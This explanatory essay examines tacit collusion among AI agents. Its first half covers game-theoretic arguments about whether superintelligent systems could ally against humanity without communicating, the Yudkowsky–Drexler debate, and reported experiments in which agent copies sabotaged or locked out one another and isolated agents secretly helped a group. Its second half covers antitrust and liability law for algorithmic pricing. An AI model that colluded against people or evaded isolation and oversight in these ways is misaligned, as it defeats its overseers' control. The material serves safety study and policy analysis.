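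The example also assumes that the loser honours the coin toss. Once the humans are gone, the losing system gets nothing if it gives up, so it does better to fight for any chance of winning. The winner can predict this and may attack first. Unlike two booksellers, the systems have no later round in which to punish cheating.

The alliance might still form. Suppose two systems are equally strong and fighting each other would destroy 30 percent of what they are fighting over. Each then has a 50 percent chance of winning the remaining 70 percent, for an expected share of 35 percent. That is less than the 50 percent each would get from an even split without fighting, but better than being shut down.

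If the systems are unequal, the weaker one has much less reason to join. If it has a 5 percent chance of winning the fight, its expected payoff is only 0.035. *Scheming AIs* raises a similar doubt about a model that comes from a second-tier developer and foresees an AI uprising. Many systems with different values may be competing for power by then, and this model might end up with nothing.

The systems could avoid fighting each other if they could bind themselves to an agreement. One suggestion is that they jointly build a successor whose goals are a weighted mix of theirs, then hand it everything they control. They would have to check that the successor really had those goals, and each would have an incentive to tamper with it in its own favour. They would almost certainly need to communicate to build it.

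### Could humans win over one of the systems?

If the systems have nothing in common but an interest in power, one of them might side with humans against the other. Suppose any two of the three parties (two AI systems and humanity) can defeat the third and share a prize of 1. If the systems agree to take 0.5 each, humans can offer one of them 0.6 and keep 0.4, which makes both better off. But the system left out can then offer humans 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 they would otherwise get. No agreement is stable, because the excluded party can always make one of the others a better offer. Hughes and colleagues saw something similar when all three of their agents could sign contracts.

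This example treats humans as an equal party. Suppose the two systems together are certain to win, but humans allied with one system would win only with probability $w$. The human offer of 0.6 is then worth $0.6w$, which is less than 0.5 if $w$ is below about 83 percent. If $w$ is below 50 percent, humans can't outbid the other system even by offering everything.

There are other reasons to expect humans to be left out. Humans can't verify whether a system is on their side. The system may doubt that humans would keep their promise once the other system was gone, a weakness the coin toss shares. And an alliance that doesn't need humans gains nothing by giving them a share.

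Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky gives too little weight to the power that humans will have at the start. Systems that are only somewhat more capable than people would operate in a world that people still control. Humans could reward a system for exposing a plot as well as punish it for joining one.

Take the two systems from the coin toss, and suppose humans offer 0.1 to any system that reports the plan, which always defeats it. A system that joins gets 0.5 if the other joins too and nothing if the other reports. If $x$ is the probability that the other joins, joining is better when

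$$0.5x > 0.1,$$

so each system joins if it thinks the chance is above 20 percent. With twenty systems, an equal share is worth only 0.05, and the same reward of 0.1 is better than success. Even if the reward is only 0.01, a system should join only if there is more than a 20 percent chance that all nineteen others will. If their choices are independent, each of them must be about 92 percent likely to join.

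Yudkowsky would deny that the choices are independent, since the systems reach them by predicting each other. If all twenty reason the same way, the chance that all join could be close to the chance that one does. The size of the reward also depends on what the systems want. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants to make at least one paperclip. Humans could almost fully satisfy that goal, so the model would gain very little from taking over the world. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible would be much harder to satisfy.

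The counter-alliance looks more promising if at least one system cares somewhat about people. Such a system would want humans in its alliance even if they brought little power, and might use its abilities to find other systems like it. Systems with no goals in common might split up once they had won, or even before. On this view, cooperation among AI systems could help humans as well as hurt them.

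Bengio and colleagues think it is very important to study conflicts between AI systems aligned with human interests and systems trying to disempower humanity. They add that a friendly superintelligence might not be enough to protect humanity, because defence can be slower than attack. If a hostile system started a pandemic, a friendly one might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production would still take time, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

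Another hope is that AI systems will become more capable gradually, while subject to human laws throughout, and will obey those laws because everyone else does. Critics usually reply that superintelligences could agree on new rules once they no longer needed the old ones. Gradual progress would still give people more time to notice which systems follow the rules even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

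### Drexler's case for systems that don't collude

The argument so far assumes that each superintelligence is a single agent with lasting goals. Drexler rejects this assumption in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, calling intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and arguing that people can steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. A system might be superhuman at designing a bridge or finding flaws in a plan and have no goal that lasts beyond the task.

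Drexler nevertheless allows that some systems may try to deceive people, and asks what would make it hard for them to do so together:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Effect of a refusal | The plan survives if some refuse | One refusal ruins the plan |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
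| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| Repetition | They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | All of them know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Developers have ordinary reasons to choose designs that also make collusion harder. Several different systems can propose better answers than one, and others can look for mistakes in those answers. A fixed model with no memory of earlier requests gives more consistent results. It would also have no history of cooperation to build on, and it might not know the date, who sent the request, or whether any other system was working on the same problem.

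A superintelligence might still work out from very little evidence that others like it exist, and guess that they would want to collude. Drexler answers that it should also work out that there are systems unlike it, some of them assigned to catch it, and conclude that collusion is too risky.

Critics pointed out that developers often run copies of one model, that restricting communication is hard for systems connected to the internet, and that large language models all learn from much the same text. Drexler replied that these examples show only that some arrangements would fail, and that rejecting the whole approach would require arguing that collusion defeats every arrangement, or nearly every one. His logic is correct, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to build, who needs to know how likely a particular arrangement is to work.

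Yudkowsky agreed that a formal proof of collusion was unlikely, and that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include one that betrays the rest. He thought it was a harder question whether developers could produce such a set with current training methods, which leave them with networks they don't understand. He also found it plausible that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them that would stop someone from building stronger ones six months later.

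Drexler proposed using weaker AI systems to prepare defences. They could design protective technology and test it by planning attacks on it, so that stronger systems would have little effect whatever they planned. Yudkowsky thought it safer, though still very dangerous, to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem. Systems that watch each other for deception have to become good at thinking about minds and deception, the same skills they would need to collude.

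An intermediate view is that people could design a large and varied group of systems that resists collusion, but that two systems playing against each other would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough. The reward calculation above gives this view some support, because a modest reward can break up a group of twenty more easily than a pair, provided one report is enough and the systems decide independently. Twenty copies of the same system might be no easier to break up than a pair, since their decisions might not be independent.

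### Does training reward collusion?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked for a proper argument before Drexler did. His *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) treats collusion as a serious worry but not yet a convincing one. Christiano wanted the argument's assumptions stated so that people could check them.

In the essay's example game, two agents can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point, but if the other agent stops it, that agent earns 1 and the thief loses 2. When both try to steal, each gets 1 point if neither interferes. If only one interferes, it gets 2 and the other loses 2. If both interfere, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the agents harms the cookies' owner.

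Christiano shows several ways that agents could cooperate in stealing, even though each always gains by stopping a thief. They could commit to leaving each other alone. If they can't commit, they can reward and punish each other over repeated rounds. Under the formula for repeated games, the threat of never letting the other steal again is enough if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the agents meet only once, they may be able to read each other's reasoning, or one may be able to simulate the other. A designer who blocks one of these routes may still leave another open.

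All of these routes assume that the agents are looking for any policy that brings them more points in the long run. Christiano argues that ordinary training needn't produce such agents. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to a model that would have improved its result in the situation it has just faced. Let $B_t$ be the situation in round $t$, $f_t$ the model at that time, and $u$ the reward. Under simplifying assumptions, for any fixed alternative model $f'$,

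$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(f_t(B_t),B_t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(f'(B_t),B_t)-R(T),$$

where $R(T)$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. This is the no-regret property again: over many rounds, no fixed alternative would have done noticeably better in the same situations.

Now suppose the partner steals a cookie every day and the model lets it. An alternative model that stopped every theft would have earned 1 more point a day, so the gap between their scores would grow in proportion to $T$, which the guarantee rules out. The partner might well retaliate against the alternative model, but the comparison leaves this out because it keeps the situations fixed. Training therefore pushes the model to stop the thefts, even if the model would be better off allying with the partner.

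Carlsmith describes a related case in which an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the agent that replaces it the next day. As far as Carlsmith knows, simple agents trained with a basic reinforcement learning method take the point, although they would all do better if each gave the 10 points instead.

Christiano's result applies only to systems trained on individual actions, where any long-term planning has to come from the human judgments used in training. The pricing programs in the Calvano experiment, by contrast, took later profit into account, and many language-model agents are trained on whole tasks, with the reward at the end. The guarantee also doesn't always protect the victim, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a no-regret learner can still end up charging high prices.

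The guarantee also covers only how well a model scores, and a model can score well for more than one reason. *Scheming AIs* considers models that develop goals extending far beyond their training and perform well so that nobody changes those goals. Such a model would stop every cookie thief during training but might still join an alliance afterwards. So Christiano gives a good reason to think that some training methods don't reward collusion, but he doesn't show that the resulting systems would never collude.

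### Copies of one model

Copies might not need to bargain. In Carlsmith's example of the hidden flaw in the software, if both models happened to want the same thing, the earlier one could help the later one escape and expect nothing in return. Carlsmith considers this one of the more worrying possibilities, and expects two generations of a model, or similar models from different developers, to have values much closer to each other's than to a given person's. But Carlsmith thinks different kinds of training might make the values of AI systems diverge even more than human values do. Models might also come to value the success of AI systems as a group, whatever those systems wanted.

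Copies also have similar habits. In one experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents based on the same model at the same moment to build a computer game together. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". The same options evidently stand out to many copies, which should help them find focal points.

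A conspiracy without communication would need much more agreement than this. If two of the 30 agents were picked at random, both would have chosen that branch name about 35 percent of the time. If twenty agents each had a 60 percent chance of independently picking a particular plan, all twenty would pick it about once in 27,000 attempts. These agents weren't trying to match, and matching was a nuisance for them. Agents that were trying to match might do far better.

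Agents that make the same choice don't necessarily cooperate. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Superrational players would also choose alike, but they would cooperate. In another experiment, agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

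Copies of a model don't necessarily share goals, because an agent's goals also depend on its instructions. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

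This gives Yudkowsky some support, since one of the most capable models nearly always found a way to stop fighting. But Anthropic found that more capable models weren't always better at making peace, and some Mythos runs reached a truce only after one agent had locked out the rest. The agents also made peace by writing to each other, and in many cases they asked a human to step in. The experiment didn't pit the agents against people, so it can't show whether they would have made peace with each other at human expense.

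Outside the laboratory, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation risked failing their own tasks to help a group. These agents had found a way to exchange messages, so this was not coordination without communication. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

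### What the disagreement turns on

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about what superintelligence will be like and partly about what people will do with it. An alliance against humanity without communication becomes more likely the more of these conditions hold:

- **Lasting goals.** The systems want things that go beyond their current task, and would gain far more from taking power than from anything humans could offer.
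- **Prediction.** They can tell without messages whether the others will join, and humans can't.
- **Commitment.** They expect to divide the gains without a ruinous fight, or they are so sure of being shut down that even a fight would be better.
- **Weak humans.** People, with whatever AI systems side with them, have too little power to be worth allying with but are still enough of a threat to be worth removing.
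- **No spoilers.** Few systems have to take part, or a refusal by one doesn't ruin the plan.
- **Similarity.** The systems share goals, or habits of reasoning that lead them to the same plan.

Nobody can yet measure how well superintelligences would predict each other or keep promises. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a superintelligence built to solve tasks alone would probably not cooperate. If cooperation takes practice, such systems might be as bad at working with each other as with people.

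Developers, however, are already giving agents practice at coordinating. Anthropic considers it crucial for agents to learn this, and expects groups that specialise and share their work to outdo agents that search separately. In one of its tests, 45 agents looked for software flaws with identical instructions and a shared forum. They were copies that could all talk to each other and see each other's results, so the test met several of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. The agents were doing what Anthropic wanted, but training that makes them better at such work could also make them better at cooperating when people don't want them to. Drexler's safeguards depend on developers choosing separate, varied systems with narrow tasks, but demand for agents that work well in teams encourages developers to choose otherwise.

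## Who is liable when no human agreed to collude?

Suppose the booksellers' customers discover that two pricing programs have kept books at $18 instead of $12, and sue both shops. Even if they can prove how much they overpaid, they would probably lose in the United States or Europe, because neither manager agreed to anything. AI agents could also harm people who aren't their customers, for example by causing a blackout. Those victims would have to rely on the general law on accidents and defective products, which is hard to apply to harm that many agents cause together.

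### Why competition law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so judges apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is automatically illegal. The people who make one can go to prison, and their customers can sue for three times the overcharge.

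The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on hotel-pricing software, explains what counts as an agreement. Plaintiffs must show something like a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme." They seldom have direct evidence of this, so they may use circumstantial evidence. Showing that the firms charged similar prices or raised them at the same time isn't enough. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors," such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs that the firms exchanged assurances.

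Motive and irrational conduct are weaker evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers. The Third Circuit notes that a seller in such a market may hesitate to cut its price simply because its rivals would notice and cut theirs. Tacit collusion works this way in the theory of repeated games, and it is lawful.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1972 case about dyes, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as cooperation that firms knowingly substitute for the risks of competition, even without a full agreement. A 1975 case about sugar makes this definition less likely to cover the booksellers, because the court added that firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, as long as they have no direct or indirect contact aimed at influencing one another. In 1993 the court held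 that parallel prices for wood pulp would prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

Very little contact can be enough for liability. Many Lithuanian travel agencies used an online booking system called Eturas. Its administrator sent them a message about limiting discounts to 3 percent and then built the limit into the software. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that courts could presume an agency had joined a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself. This presumption depended on the administrator's message, though the agencies hadn't needed to speak to each other.

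### Could a court order a firm to ignore its rivals?

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether tacit collusion should be illegal too. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later headed the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued against making it illegal in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). He reasoned that a seller that keeps its price high because its rivals would match any cut is behaving rationally, just like a seller in a crowded market that charges the going price. He also couldn't see what a court would order the firm to do instead. A firm could hardly obey an order to set prices without considering its rivals, because doing so would be irrational.

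In the logit market from the pricing experiments, a seller's most profitable price depends on what its rival charges, so even a competitive seller has to consider its rival's price. A court could set prices, but it would have to revise them whenever costs or demand changed, as regulators do for electricity and water.

Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that firms in such a market keep prices high by choice, not necessity, and that each relies on the others to do the same. He compared a price increase to an offer that rivals accept by raising their own prices, and concluded that the Sherman Act could cover tacit collusion. He argued that courts wouldn't need to tell firms how to set prices, because the threat of fines and damages would make collusion unprofitable.

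As a judge, Posner followed the established rule. In 2015 he wrote in a ruling on text-message prices that the evidence against four mobile phone companies didn't prove more than tacit collusion.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, argued in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that the established rule can be perverse. Firms need to talk only when collusion is difficult, so the law is most lenient in markets where collusion is easy and may do the most harm. If capable AI agents can easily collude without messages, they would be an extreme case of this problem.

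Software also weakens part of Turner's objection, because an engineer can remove a rival's price from a program's inputs, while a court can't remove it from a manager's mind. But that wouldn't guarantee low prices. The sellers that Baek and colleagues modelled ignored their rivals entirely, and their prices still rose to the monopoly level in some conditions.

### Four ways that software can be involved

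Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two competition lawyers, described four scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017). Evidence of an agreement gets weaker from the first to the last:

| Scenario | What happens | Is there an agreement between rivals? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People fix prices and use software to carry out the plan | Yes | Poster sellers on Amazon |
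| Hub and spoke | Rivals use the same software or supplier, which coordinates their prices | Perhaps, depending on what they knew and accepted | The allegations against RealPage |
| Predictable agent | Each firm designs its own software to react to rivals in ways that discourage price cuts | No, though a firm may have intended the result | Some repricing rules |
| Digital eye | Programs told to maximise profit learn to collude by themselves | No | The simulations by Calvano and colleagues |

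The poster sellers were an easy case because people had already broken the law by agreeing to fix prices, and the software just made their cartels easier to run. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to set the agreed prices. The next year, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined a seller called Trod, which had agreed with a rival that they wouldn't undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement.

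Real software doesn't always fit one scenario. The German petrol stations may belong in any of the last three, because economists don't know which programs the stations used. Two shops that each use an agent based on the same language model resemble both the second and the fourth scenarios. They share a supplier, but the supplier may not know that they compete.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

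Hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City bought pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. Guests in both cities sued, and the appeals courts reached different results.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the Las Vegas hotels, which had adopted Cendyn's pricing software at different times between 2004 and about 2014. The software recommended room prices at least daily and could take rivals' public prices into account. According to the complaint, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted its recommendations 90 percent of the time.

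The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice, but dropped this claim on appeal. Their remaining claim was that the separate contracts between Cendyn and each hotel had together raised prices. The judges held that such a contract doesn't restrain competition between hotels. Each hotel remained free to set its own price and still had a reason to undercut the others. Bea compares the software to a market research firm. If several hotels hire the firm and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but they are still competing.

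The ruling leaves two questions open. The judges said their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential data with another, which the guests hadn't alleged. They also didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives an outside party binding control over its prices. The second question could matter for firms that let an outside company's AI agent set prices without approval. The American Antitrust Institute tried to have a larger group of judges rehear the case (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The ruling stood, and on 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

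On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City case go ahead. These guests did allege an agreement between the hotels. They said that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, that Cendyn's software combined this information to recommend prices to all of them, and that every hotel knew this. Hotels could override a recommendation, but Cendyn allegedly told them to do so only in extreme circumstances and scored them on how often they did.

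The judges also considered it suspicious that the hotels kept prices up while rooms stood empty. Casino hotels traditionally sell rooms cheaply because guests spend money on gambling. But according to the complaint, occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22 percent. A Cendyn executive had publicly encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" in prices. The Third Circuit reasoned that if each hotel expected the others not to undercut it, this supports an inference of collusion, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation."

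The pricing experiments suggest that software can keep prices high without any agreement between hotels, either because it misjudges how many customers a price increase will lose or because it has learned to expect retaliation for price cuts. But the judges were deciding only whether the complaint was plausible, so they had to assume that its allegations were true. They sent the case back to the trial court, where the guests still have to prove the allegations.

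Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's advisory, calls this the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, and presents it as a break with the Ninth Circuit. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Ninth Circuit decided whether separate contracts are enough for liability without an agreement between rivals, while the court here decided whether guests had plausibly alleged such an agreement.

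### RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and added six large property managers to the suit in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies, and the software used it to recommend rents to their rivals. The software also had "guardrails" that tended to raise rents by overriding its normal calculations. The government claimed that landlords broke section 1 both by sharing the data and by agreeing with RealPage to use software that aligned their prices.

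US competition agencies had already argued for a broad reading of "agreement" in such cases. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the agencies consider it enough if a supplier invites competitors to act together and the competitors accept by signing up, even if they never deal with each other directly.

RealPage settled the government's case in November 2025, so no court ruled on this argument in that case. Under the settlement, the software generally may not use rivals' private data to recommend a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. If the software limits how far rents can fall, it must also apply the same kind of limit to how far they can rise. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years.

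A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina continued its own case, according to WSOC-TV. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements in that case (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

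The government also kept pursuing landlords. In July 2026 it filed a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the settlement bars Willow Bridge from using rivals' private data to set rents and from agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product. The company must also let the government inspect the code of any pricing software of its own.

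All three disputes are about software that rivals shared. In two of them, the claim that survived or led to a settlement also depended on shared private data. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied had no common supplier and saw only posted prices and their own profits. The RealPage settlement would allow those inputs, since it lets software use a landlord's own data and anything public. Two landlords whose programs separately learned to keep rents high could comply with every rule on data and still collude tacitly.

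### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amends the state's main competition law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitor data, public or private, to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring someone into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

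AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. This helps them get internal documents and software. But they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion, and two bookshops whose separate programs drifted to $18 would have engaged in neither.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes but goes further. It applies to software that collects data on rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or occupancy levels. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations breaks the law even if there is no evidence of an agreement with another landlord. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that a ban covering public information violates its freedom of speech.

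New York's law focuses on how the software works, which avoids the need to prove what landlords were thinking. But it targets services that coordinate landlords, and it is much less clear that it would apply to two landlords who each trained their own program.

### The position in the EU and the UK

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape responsibility for illegal pricing by blaming an algorithm. The guidelines compare the algorithm to an employee or outside adviser working under the firm's direction. The firm is therefore responsible if its algorithm takes part in a concerted practice, but this doesn't make watching a rival's public prices a concerted practice.

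The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem involving people in a 2016 case about bids to supply food to Latvian schools. An outside contractor had helped several competing bidders with their offers. The court held that a bidder was responsible for the contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, knew of the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. If this test were applied to AI agents, published experiments could become important evidence, because a firm that had read that its pricing agent tends to collude would find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the collusion. But the contractor in the Latvian case had used one bidder's offer to prepare others, which goes well beyond responding to public prices.

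UK law has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements and concerted practices. In a 2021 review of how algorithms can cause harm, the Competition and Markets Authority warned that simple pricing programs might learn to collude tacitly without sharing information, but said it was unclear how likely this was in real markets.

The UK authority can also investigate a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor concluded that British cement producers were coordinating tacitly. It decided to make one of them sell a plant, and to stop producers from sending customers general letters announcing price increases, because rivals could learn from them. Such remedies answer Turner's objection fairly well, since they change the market without telling any firm to set its prices irrationally. However, they are slow and don't compensate customers who overpaid.

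### Banning the strategy instead of the agreement

In the article that introduced the two booksellers, Harrington argues that software removes one reason for requiring an agreement. Courts can't observe a manager's plan to punish a rival, so they look for conversations about it. When a program sets the prices, the plan is in its code, and investigators can read the code or enter invented prices and see how the program responds.

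Harrington would therefore make some pricing algorithms illegal in themselves because of how they respond to rivals. Researchers would first have to work out which ones:

1. They run learning programs in simulated markets until some have settled on high prices and others on competitive prices.
2. They look for features that are common in the first group and rare in the second, such as a price cut that punishes a rival for undercutting.
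3. They forbid programs with those features and repeat the simulation. A good rule lowers prices without stopping programs from responding to changes in costs and demand.

A firm that used a forbidden algorithm would be liable even if it had never communicated with a competitor. This would cover Ezrachi and Stucke's last two scenarios, where current law mostly imposes no liability.

Collusion is hard to distinguish from competition because competitors also respond to each other. Tran and Yu calculated that even a seller interested only in today's profit would match part of a rival's price cut. A rule forbidding programs from matching much more than that would also ban a shop's promise to match any competitor's price, which many customers like. Such promises can keep prices high, as Shell's did in Germany, so perhaps a ban would be justified. But it would be a large change to ordinary retail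 practice and would affect firms that had no thought of colluding.

The ban could also miss a lot of harm, because programs that never learned they could profit by undercutting don't punish anyone, and neither does the unresponsive seller that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described. And it could catch the wrong programs, since prices often recovered from a forced cut even in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's untrained pairs. A court would need a better test before fining anyone.

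Language-model agents make the problem harder because changing a few sentences of their instructions can change the prices they set, as Fish and colleagues found. An agent might pass a laboratory test and then behave differently after its owner edits the prompt. The law would have to cover the whole system a firm uses, including changes made after testing.

Willow Bridge has agreed to let officials look inside its pricing software, so it is harder to argue that companies would never allow this. It is also harder to argue that courts shouldn't tell firms how to design an algorithm, because RealPage's settlement already restricts its design by requiring symmetrical limits on rent increases and decreases. Both companies accepted these terms to end a lawsuit, though, and a general law would impose them on firms that nobody has accused of anything.

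### Other ways to cover tacit collusion

Lawmakers could choose a cruder rule that is easier to apply. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* discusses restrictions on how often firms change prices and on whether their algorithms can use rivals' prices. An official could check compliance without deciding whether a program is punishing a rival. The rule might work well against the harm from fast price matching. But it would also slow legitimate price cuts, and programs may still collude without rivals' prices if they can infer enough from their own sales.

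The US Federal Trade Commission might already have the power to act, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition" even when firms have made no agreement. The commission tried to use it against four makers of a petrol additive, whose separate practices, such as announcing price increases in advance, made it easier to keep prices high. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984 because it required evidence that the firms had anticompetitive intent or lacked any legitimate business reason for the practices. A firm that buys pricing software to save staff time has a legitimate business reason for doing so.

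Legislators could also still adopt Posner's original answer, which was to make tacit collusion itself illegal and let courts infer it from economic evidence. Firms would then have a strong incentive to test their AI agents before using them. They would also face a serious risk of being held liable for high prices that have an innocent cause, since economists still disagree about what produced the high prices even in simulations they can fully observe. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* favours checking agents in advance, which would at least tell a firm its legal position before it is sued.

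### When the victims aren't customers

Competition law protects people from paying too much or having too little choice. It wasn't written for agents that cut off someone's electricity or disable a safety system. For that kind of harm, victims would usually turn to negligence or product liability.

People harmed by collusion between AI agents can't sue the agents. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, with no legal personality of their own. After an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

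California has since enacted a similar principle in AB 316, in force since January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It may still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that others share the blame. These defences are likely to matter most when many agents are involved.

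In a negligence case, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. Suppose twenty companies operate large batteries that sell electricity when demand is high. Each company has its own AI agent, and every agent learns that withholding some power raises prices. One evening each agent withholds 50 megawatts. The grid has 600 megawatts to spare, so one agent doing this alone would have caused no harm, but together they withhold 1,000 megawatts and cause a blackout.

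A company could argue that it acted carefully because it tested its agent, and the agent never withheld enough power to cause a shortage. Whether a court accepts this depends largely on what the company should have foreseen. If it knew that nineteen competitors ran similar agents, testing its own agent alone would look much less careful. Published research on tacit collusion would strengthen the victims' case, especially if the company had ignored a known way to test agents in groups.

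Causation is the next problem. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If any one of the twenty companies had withheld nothing, the other nineteen would still have withheld 950 megawatts and caused the blackout, so by this test no company caused it.

### Dividing the blame

Courts have handled versions of this problem before. In 1952 the Supreme Court of Texas heard a case in which salt water from two companies' pipelines had killed the fish in a lake, and nobody could tell which fish each company had killed. The court let the lake's owner recover the full loss from either company, a rule called joint and several liability. A company that pays the full amount can then try to recover a share from the others.

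California's courts went further in two other cases. In a case decided in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one shot hit a man in the eye. The court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his, and held both liable if neither could. A case decided in 1980 involved a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters often couldn't identify the manufacturer, so the court allowed them to recover damages from each company according to its share of the market.

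The battery case most resembles the lake case, because every company contributed to the harm. Many US courts would accept that each contribution was a cause, even though none was necessary or sufficient by itself. If the blackout did $2 billion of damage, equal shares would be $100 million each. Under full joint and several liability, victims could collect the whole $2 billion from the richest company, although many US states have limited this rule.

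But these cases don't settle whether anyone was at fault. Both hunters had been careless, whereas a battery company may have done everything that experts then recommended. If courts find that none of the twenty was careless, there is no blame to divide. That finding is more likely when the agents' coordination is more surprising.

Tacit collusion also makes it harder to find the people responsible. If the agents had exchanged messages, the victims could use them to identify who took part. Without messages, the victims would have to show that twenty separate decisions to withhold power were connected. If some of the companies used the same model, the victims might do better to sue its developer than any of those companies.

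### Liability without fault in the EU

Product liability can help because victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured them, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software is a product, including AI systems. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

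Several of its rules suit harm caused by interacting agents. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If a case is so technically complex that victims would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that it caused the damage, a court can presume whichever of these they have shown to be likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, victims can claim full compensation from any of them.

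In the battery example, people injured in the blackout might sue the companies that made the agents. They would have to persuade a court that an agent was defective because of what it did alongside its competitors' agents. The directive refers to products used together, for example through a connection, but twenty rival batteries on one grid do not clearly fit that description. A developer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Individual countries can remove this defence, and each published experiment on collusion makes it harder to use.

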